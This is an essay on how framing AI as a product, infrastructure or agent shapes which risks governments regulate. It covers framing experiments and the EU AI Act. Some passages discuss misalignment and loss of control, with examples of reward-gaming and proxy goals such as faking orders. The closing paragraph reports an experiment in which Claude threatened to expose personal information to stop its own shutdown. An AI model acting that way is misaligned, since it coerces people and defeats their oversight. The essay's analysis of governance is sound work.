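# How policy framings of AI as product, infrastructure or agent determine which risks are governed

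## What it means to classify AI as a product, infrastructure or an agent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose label for systems as different as spam filters, programs that rank job applicants, and models that write software and operate computers with little supervision. A government that wants to regulate or promote AI has to say what kind of thing it considers AI to be. Some laws treat AI as a product that its maker must make safe before selling it. Many national strategies treat it as infrastructure, comparable to a power grid, which the country has to build and protect. More recent texts describe AI systems as agents, which act by themselves and may act wrongly. Each classification brings different rules about who has obligations, when they must meet them and which harms they must prevent.

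One system can fit all three descriptions. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an early AI agent. According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), it used a web browser much as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries or book flights. Suppose a travel firm offers its customers a similar system, and it buys a family non-refundable tickets to the wrong city.

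When a travel firm's AI system buys a family non-refundable tickets, the risks that get attention depend on how the system is classified. A lawyer who thinks of it as a product will look first at the company that built it. The harm is a defect that cost a buyer money, and the dispute will be about whether the company tested the system well enough before selling it. An official in charge of infrastructure would worry far less about the family's loss than about an outage, a break-in, or a foreign supplier cutting off access, because thousands of travel firms may depend on the same model and the same few data centres. Responsibility then lies with the data centres' operators, and perhaps with the state that let the dependence grow. If the system is classified as an agent, the main questions are who gave the instruction to buy, whether it permitted non-refundable tickets, and whether the system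 was following the family's wishes at all. The family, the travel firm and the developer could each be blamed.

### Frames and what they leave out

Researchers who study political communication call such a description a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) gave a definition that much later work has used: to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news about foreign affairs. In that frame, certain events, such as civil wars, were the problem and communist rebels were the cause. The moral judgement was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was for the United States to support the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a text contain none of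 them.

In the product frame, the problem is that unsafe systems reach buyers, the cause is a careless maker, the moral judgement is that those who profit from selling a product should be held responsible for it, and the remedy is a check before sale. Entman adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, since focusing on one aspect of an issue draws attention away from others.

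The political theorist Carol Bacchi makes a similar point in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (2012), but starts with the remedy and works back to the problem it assumes. If a government offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, it implies that a lack of training has held them back. Bacchi then asks what this account leaves unquestioned, such as the role of hiring managers, and how it limits what people can discuss as relevant. Bacchi is interested in assumptions that policymakers have not examined, and an official can write a narrow problem into a law without meaning to hide anything.

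The same method works on AI policy. A subsidy for data centres implies that the country has too little computing power, and an official who administers it has no particular reason to ask whether the models running there behave as their developers intended. A rule that requires tests before sale implies that danger begins when a system leaves the developer. It leaves unexamined what the developer does with a powerful model inside its own laboratory before any sale. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors for AI, records this objection to the product frame and also the objection that product law fits poorly where AI affects fundamental rights in ways that do not look like harm to a consumer.

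### Metaphors and legal classifications

Some framings of AI only describe it and don't oblige anyone to do anything. Boine recounts an example in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" to describe AI.

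A legal classification states what kind of thing AI is and thereby places it under a body of rules. Digital assets are a clear example from outside AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American authorities treat Bitcoin as property for federal tax and as a commodity under the futures regulator's rules, and that they treat digital assets as securities when they meet the legal test for an investment contract. Calling Bitcoin "digital gold" doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, but once a court decides that a token is a security, its seller has duties that did not apply to a seller of property.

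Metaphors do enter the law, though. Artists who sued the makers of image generators argued that these models are essentially collage tools, which store compressed copies of the training pictures and combine them. Others replied that a model resembles an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy. A judge who accepts one of these comparisons has nearly decided whether there was infringement. Metaphors can also influence spending. The 2021 commission urged large federal investment in chip factories, and in 2022 Congress passed a law with $52 billion in subsidies for them. But releasing the money took a statute, and a strategy document does not give anyone a duty or a budget just by calling AI the new electricity.

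### The three frames

The product frame treats AI as an item with a maker and an intended use. Someone checks it before sale, and someone is held responsible if it proves defective. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use for an inspector to check, because it can do many tasks and other firms can build it into many different systems.

The infrastructure frame presents AI as a foundation of the economy and the state that a country must build, supply, secure and keep independent of other countries. This frame contains two quite different attitudes to danger. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how comparisons with nuclear plants and aviation have led to proposals for safety tests before deployment, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Comparisons with past industrial revolutions have led to investment in computing and a race for leadership, with little attention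 to effects on individuals and communities. To understand how a government that calls AI infrastructure views its dangers, one therefore also has to know which comparison the government has in mind.

The agent frame presents AI as something that acts by itself.

Product, infrastructure and agent are not the only ways to frame AI. The Institute for Law & AI counted 55 analogies in expert and public debate, including AI as a brain, a weapon, a mirror to humanity and a pollutant. For legal purposes, the most important omission from the three is probably the intermediary, a service that carries content between people and that governments regulate much as they regulate social media platforms. Drafters also mix frames. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, the EU's AI Act alternates between treating AI as a product, as infrastructure embedded in regulated sectors, and as an intermediary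 that must disclose information, while Chinese policy treats AI as a strategic industry, as information infrastructure and as a channel for content.

They call this habit the "analogy trap" and blame it for a patchwork of contradictory rules. They propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. Their diagnosis seems too sweeping. A tax office and a futures regulator have different jobs, so it is not obviously a mistake for them to classify the same asset differently. Mixed classification does damage when a harm falls between the categories. Boine gives a possible example in companion chatbots, programs that simulate friendship or romance. The essay links one of them to the suicide of a fourteen-year-old. These chatbots fit none of the EU's listed high-risk uses, and they typically run on models too small to fall under the rules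 for the most powerful ones.

### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" has two meanings, and they lead to different worries. In the delegate sense, an agent carries out tasks for somebody else, as an estate agent does. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The goal sense comes from computer science, where an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. One definition from the 1990s, which Kolt quotes, describes the system as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda" and includes no principal.

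Recent official definitions tend to describe an agent as something that pursues goals, but they leave unclear whose goals those are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over long periods. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, by a working group of government officials, a human principal sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system chooses the steps.

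Both senses can apply to one case. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The delegate sense raises questions of authority, such as whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether it must report back, whether it may hand work to other agents, and who is liable if a third party is harmed. The goal sense concerns what the system is actually working towards. However well the user drafts the instruction, training may have left the system with a target that only resembles profit, such as a high sales figure, which it could also reach by faking orders.

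American law does not recognise a program as an agent in the delegate sense. The *Restatement* classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which makes an AI system legally more like a tool than an employee. Kolt notes that the rule applies only "at present" and that scholars disagree about it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of agent because a human agent consents to the relationship and can be disciplined with legal penalties, while an AI system does not consent and penalties do not work on it in the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a system acting for a person has legal consequences much as a human agent does, but lacks the arrangements for identity, accountability and enforcement that developed for human agents. It cites two remedies proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One would tie every AI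 agent to a legally responsible human. The other would give the agent legal personality and its own assets, from which a court could order payment. Until lawmakers choose, a government can describe AI as an agent without settling who is responsible for it.

### Misalignment, loss of control and systemic risk

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, extends this definition to the intentions of particular communities and society as a whole. The broader definition matters because a system that helps a fraudster is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

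Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, developers set a goal that only imperfectly captures what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from sound training data. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Because the agent had behaved correctly in training, an inspector who tested it on similar levels before sale would have passed it.

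Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

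Active loss of control would require that an AI system have sufficient capabilities, have a propensity to use them against human control, and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. The first two conditions depend largely on the developer. The third depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what permissions it has, and whoever runs the power grid, bank or cloud service decides these things. So even an official who thinks of AI only as infrastructure, not as an agent, could prevent some loss of control by limiting permissions.

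Loss of control differs from misalignment, though writers often conflate them. Misalignment makes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, more likely, but people could also deliberately direct a system to do this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make humans lose control even if no AI gains it. If that is right, a law that covers only misaligned systems leaves out part of the risk.

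"Systemic risk" is the easiest of the three terms to misread, because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In EU AI law, it means a large-scale risk arising from what the most capable general-purpose models can do. In wider use, it means a risk that spreads through a whole system, such as dependence on one supplier. Bengio and colleagues use a version of the wider sense and warn in their glossary that the EU's differs. For them, systemic risks come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society, and not directly from AI capabilities. They include risks to labour markets and human autonomy in this category but class loss of control as a malfunction, while the EU counts it as a systemic risk.

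The wider sense fits the infrastructure frame. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that the risk of AI as infrastructure differs from the risk of an AI system, and that assessing it should cover dependency, concentration, lock-in and how easily one supplier could replace another. A country's economy could come to depend on a single company even if every model there passed its safety tests.

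### Five questions

Asking the same five questions of each policy text shows what a classification does: how the text describes AI, who holds the duty, what triggers that duty, which harms count, and which instrument applies. The table gives typical answers, but individual governments may depart from them.

| | Product frame | Infrastructure frame | Agent frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An item with a maker and an intended use | A base that the economy and state rely on | Something that acts by itself |
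| Duty-holder | Maker, importer or seller | Operator, supplier, often the state | User, deployer or developer (unsettled) |
| Trigger | Sale, or an injury from a defect | A designation as critical, a public contract, an outage | A grant of permissions, a harmful act, a capability that tests reveal |
| Harms | Injury, financial loss | Outage, sabotage, dependence | Breach of instructions, misalignment, loss of control |
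| Instrument | Safety standards, liability | Subsidies, security rules, export controls | Oversight duties, registration of agents, liability |

The first question shows which body of rules the drafters had in mind. The list of harms shows what they thought worth preventing, and the instrument shows how enforceable the duty is, since a court order and a voluntary guideline can have the same wording. The duty-holder is the person or body that a rule obliges to act, and the trigger is the event that brings the rule into force for a given system, such as placing it on the market. These two deserve the most attention, because a warning without a duty-holder obliges nobody to act, and a duty-holder can always argue that the duty does not apply yet if no trigger is specified.

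A government can therefore name a risk without governing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss of control at length, including definitions, conditions and open problems, but by design it makes no specific policy recommendations, and its publication did not require anyone to act differently. A national strategy can contain the same kind of passage, and readers may easily mistake the warning there for a policy.

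A rule can also govern a risk without naming it. A requirement that a human operator be able to halt a machine governs part of the risk of loss of control, even if the people who drafted it had never heard the term. Counting how often a text mentions misalignment is therefore a poor measure of what it does to address the problem.

### Classification and attention: a hypothesis

How policymakers classify AI may decide which risks a government attends to. Boine argues roughly this, saying that policymakers' stories about AI determine what the regulatory framework covers. The main evidence is the history of the EU's AI Act. Its first drafters had seen years of scandals over biased algorithms, including a hiring tool that marked down women and a Dutch fraud-detection system that led to false accusations against thousands of families, and their list of high-risk uses closely resembles a list of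 those scandals. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers worried about catastrophic risk described AI instead as a capability that grows with computing power, and lawmakers added rules that depend on the amount of computing used in training.

The sequence is consistent with the claim, but also with other explanations. The scandals might have led to the same list however people had classified AI. The EU also has broad powers to harmonise rules for goods in its internal market, so its drafters may have used product law because those powers were available. Regulatory choices can also shape the framing. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of which interests won the contest to shape it. If that holds for legislation, a government first decides what it is willing to regulate, then picks a description of AI that suits. Entman also warned that finding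 a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, a question on which experiments provide some evidence.

The link between how a government classifies AI and which risks it attends to is a testable hypothesis. If it is true, governments that classify AI in the same way should tend to leave the same risks with nobody responsible for them, even when their politics differ. A government that changes its classification should remove duties from some parties and impose them on others, even when its view of the dangers has not changed. Evidence against the hypothesis would include two governments that both classify AI as a product when only one requires anybody to prevent loss of control, or a government that keeps the same duties in force through every change of classification.

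## What experiments show about the power of framing

Psychologists test framing by randomly assigning people to read one of two differently worded versions of the same facts, so a consistent difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. Nobody can run that test on governments, because a ministry that calls AI infrastructure differs in many other ways from one that calls it a product. Experiments therefore provide the cleanest evidence that a description can change a judgement. But most measure what members of the public think a few minutes after reading a short text.

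### The disease problem

The best-known experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at two universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the programmes' results described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

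| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Program A: "200 people will be saved" (72 percent chose it) | Program B: a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28 percent) |
| Deaths | Program C: "400 people will die" (22 percent) | Program D: a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78 percent) |

Programs A and C are the same, since 400 people die if 200 out of 600 survive, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet support for the certain option fell from 72 to 22 percent. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 lives doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worth less than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 lives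 also doesn't feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so people thinking about deaths prefer to gamble.

University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal, which suggests that professional training offers little protection. It is less clear whether the effect would survive in a ministry, because at least one related mistake disappeared once people could see it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two separate choices about money, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that was plainly worse than the pair they had turned down. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. Many people review a draft law, and one of them would probably notice that saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die.

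Tversky and Kahneman cite a finding closer to regulation, from unpublished work by three other psychologists. People considered a hypothetical vaccine that halved their risk of a disease. They liked it better when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. By the same logic, a law that eliminates one listed hazard may look better than a law that reduces the overall danger by the same amount.

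### Crime as a beast or a virus

Calling AI a product or an agent compares it to something familiar, so experiments on metaphor are more relevant here than the two disease problems, which restate the same numbers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted to tackle causes such as poverty and poor schooling. Only 3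 percent of the students said that the metaphor had influenced them.

The effect persisted among 253 adults online (71 percent against 54 percent) when the two versions differed by a single word in the opening sentence. It disappeared when participants wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The word apparently made a difference only when it described crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, later found an effect even when people chose from a list of solutions instead of thinking up their own.

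In one of the 2011 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 178 people which aspect of Addison they would investigate before recommending anything. Of those who had read a report calling crime a beast, 40 percent chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those whose report called it a virus. In a further experiment, the researchers moved the metaphor to the end of the report, and it no longer affected what people wanted to investigate. An early metaphor may therefore lead people towards evidence that fits it.

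Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the effect and failed. They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version and no record of what people thought before reading. They added a version that called crime simply "a problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's preferences beforehand. Participants ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. This result is more informative than those of the other three experiments, which had about 250 people each and less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect.

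Reading about crime did shift opinion, whatever the metaphor. In the American experiment that measured opinion before and after reading, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues attribute this to mere exposure to the text. But the earlier question was about the country's top ten cities and the later one about a city where crime had just surged, so some of the change may have been a sensible response to a different case.

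Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the failure came from one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but people in a new survey rated them closer to social reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined data from the largest replication with a new experiment. When they still counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to increase support for enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, the original pattern returned, with 34.0 percent choosing enforcement after the beast metaphor and 29.6 percent after the virus. The survey gave them a reason to reclassify the policy, but an effect that changes direction with the classification of one answer is weak evidence.

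Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. In it, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4 percent of those who read about it as a virus. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that metaphors made a bigger difference than party loyalty. Here the metaphor changed the result by less than eight percentage points, while Republicans and Democrats were about 22 points apart. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than it first appeared.

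### The average effect

The meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants, to estimate the metaphors' average effect. Combining studies makes the estimate less dependent on any one team's choices. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction only about 53 times in 100.

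That average combines two kinds of study with different results. In 55 of the studies, the metaphor lay in particular words, such as "battle" or "attack" in a text about politics, and the effect was only 0.04. In the other 36, it lay in the way the text approached its whole subject, and the effect was 0.22. News stories can treat an election as a sports contest, for instance, by reporting mainly who is ahead, without using the word "race". The product frame in a statute is more like this second kind, since a law can organise everything around makers and sales without drawing attention to the comparison. But some of the larger effect may come from the information in the text, since a story about who is ahead contains different information from one about the candidates' policies.

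Metaphors also changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes such as support for a policy (0.10). Brugman and colleagues found no clear effect on what people intended to do, and none of the studies measured political behaviour.

In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) looked at political framing in general, not only metaphors, and reached a higher estimate. Across 138 experiments, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behaviour. Neither meta-analysis gives much support to the claim that a description of AI changes what people do.

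### Words for AI

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, mainly with British participants, to test whether the term "artificial intelligence" itself affects how people see a system. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to. They considered artificial intelligence harder for humans to control than a computer, a computer program or a robot, and more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 14 percent of the variation in each of these two ratings. It did not affect whether participants thought the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, which ranged from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

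The ratings of control matter most here, since someone who thinks a system is controllable has less reason to worry about losing control of it. But these ratings are hard to interpret because the participants received no description of the system. Those who read "computer" may have pictured a desktop machine, while those who read "artificial intelligence" pictured something else. Their ratings would then differ because they were rating different things, which is not a framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

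The second experiment avoided this problem by describing a specific decision. Its 622 participants read about Chris, an employee. In one story a system told Chris which machine part to check, and in the other it evaluated his calls with customers. Only the system's name varied, except that one group read about a human manager instead. Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer. The name had no effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning maintenance work, so a government could not count on one term to make AI sound reassuring for every task.

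Langer and colleagues told all participants that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention", so they changed the noun but kept the system's independence constant. Their results therefore cannot show what happens when one text describes AI as a tool and another describes it as an agent. They also did not ask whether participants wanted more regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, suggests that describing AI this way makes speculative agents and minds easier to imagine, but calls for further research on the specific causal role of such language.

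### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI policy rely on a framing effect when they argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

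*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions the steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk creates hype and investment, which draw effort away from those harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. In another version, the talk gives technology executives a prominent role in the debate. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent.

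Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how serious they would be.

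Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. The only sign that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference easily explained by chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably due to chance too.

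Respondents in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that raise concern rather than trying to measure it neutrally. Even so, if extinction stories were crowding out everyday worries, we would not expect those worries to remain so dominant.

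However, survey ratings don't test whether institutions neglect one danger when they focus on another. A respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with twenty inspectors has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also separates individuals from institutions. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Testing that claim would require tracking budgets and staff over time.

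### From one reader to a ministry

Governments rarely hear a single description of AI. While officials draft a law, companies may describe AI as a source of growth, civil-rights groups as a source of discrimination and safety researchers as a possible threat to human control. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames. People who already have firm views may also use a frame to confirm them. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) found that frames used during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, regardless of which side the frames favoured. A warning about loss of control might likewise strengthen a minister's commitment to attracting data centres.

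When a study had exposed people to a frame repeatedly or questioned them more than once, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure or the first answer. Their averages therefore describe immediate reactions, which makes them even harder to compare with the effect of a statutory definition that officials may use for ten years. Repetition could strengthen the definition's influence, or officials could learn so much about actual AI systems that the definition stops affecting how they think.

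A legal definition can also have an effect without persuading anyone. Under a law that applies only at sale, an inspector who is convinced that an unsold model is dangerous still has no authority to examine it. Experiments on opinion do not measure this effect, so the small average effects they find are no reason to think it is small.

The experiments are more relevant to the period before a law exists, when officials decide what to find out. A ministry that starts by calling AI infrastructure might commission studies of electricity supply and chip imports but none of how models behave, and the evidence it collected would seem to confirm its starting point. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that an early metaphor affects what people choose to investigate, which makes this plausible. But their finding comes from 178 people reading about crime in an imaginary city, which is very different from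 a ministry planning its research.

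## The EU AI Act: AI as a regulated product

A legal classification can have effects without changing anyone's mind. The main example for AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which begins by stating that its purpose is to improve the European Union's internal market. The Act binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. Most of its mechanisms come from older laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and how those laws work largely determines which AI risks the Act covers.

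### How EU product-safety law works

EU law sets out the results that a company selling a toy car must achieve, such as a toy that does not choke or poison a child, but leaves the technical details to standards. European standards bodies write these at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. When the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, as a "harmonised standard", a company that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that inspectors must assume the toy meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they have evidence to the contrary. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

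The toy then goes through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Manufacturers do this themselves for many products, but riskier ones need a check by an independent body. The company then attaches the CE mark, which declares that the toy conforms, and places the toy on the market. In law, this means supplying it in the EU for the first time. From then on, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the toy and order the company to withdraw it.

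A company cannot test a product against everything that might happen to it, so it starts from the intended purpose, the use for which it designed and advertised the product. It must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, toddlers chew toy cars even though no manufacturer intends them to, so the paint must not be poisonous.

### From toys to AI systems

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. However, its level of autonomy does not determine whether it is high-risk, the category to which most of the Act's duties apply. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not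 affect the classification.

Under Article 6, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check under the laws in Annex I, or if it is a safety component of one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes such a system as inheriting its status from the product. A system is also high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

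Ranking job applicants, for example, is an Annex III use. The Act calls a company that sells a tool for this the provider, and the employers who use it deployers. Under Article 9, the provider must look for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires it to look for bias in the training data. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the tool, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the tool, the provider assesses its own conformity under Article 43, enters the tool in an EU database and attaches the CE mark. If the tool causes a serious incident, the provider must report it under Article 73, and the authorities can order a recall.

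A biased hiring tool suits this procedure well. It has one job, its provider can compare how it ranks equally qualified men and women, and the provider usually controls the data that cause the bias. A defective AI system for diagnosing disease suits it even better, since makers of medical devices already have to run safety tests and submit to outside checks. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call the Act's approach "arguably appropriate" for traditional AI, though they argue that the Act is a poor fit for agents. They point out that accuracy is a workable standard for a credit-scoring model, whose predictions can be compared with what borrowers later did.

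Even for such systems, companies have a lot of discretion. The Act requires no official approval before sale, and the standard on accuracy provides metrics but no minimum level of accuracy. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 percent, although the study was done before lawmakers had agreed on the final text.

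The Act's high-risk rules answer the five questions as follows.

| Question | Answer in the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | A machine-based system with an intended purpose |
| Who holds the duty? | Mainly the provider; deployers, importers and distributors have lighter duties |
| What triggers it? | Placing the system on the market, or putting it into service, for a high-risk use |
| Which harms count? | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
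| Which instrument applies? | Legal requirements, harmonised standards, CE marking, market surveillance and fines |

The Act can also apply to systems that are never sold. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use in the EU has a provider's duties because it puts the system into service. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that are not yet on the market.

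### Why the high-risk duties do not apply yet

As of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The original Act would have applied them from 2 August 2026 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I products, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed both dates in July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts on the same dates.

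Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on how providers should manage quality. Some of this is ordinary slowness. But toy standards draw on decades of experience with how toys break, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so the experts have to devise the tests as they write the standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Act as too burdensome and the Omnibus for only postponing the problem.

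The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system that merely adds convenience or automates a task does not qualify. Some AI inside regulated machines will probably leave the high-risk category, although lawmakers stated that they did not want to reduce protection. They changed the definition because they thought the old one covered too much. The wish to reduce duties came first, so the change is not evidence that the classification drove the decision, even though it seems to remove some duties while the view of the danger stays the same.

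### Where the product approach fits badly

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. Claude read emails showing that the simulated company's leaders planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The behavior is an example of misalignment because nobody had asked Claude to blackmail anyone.

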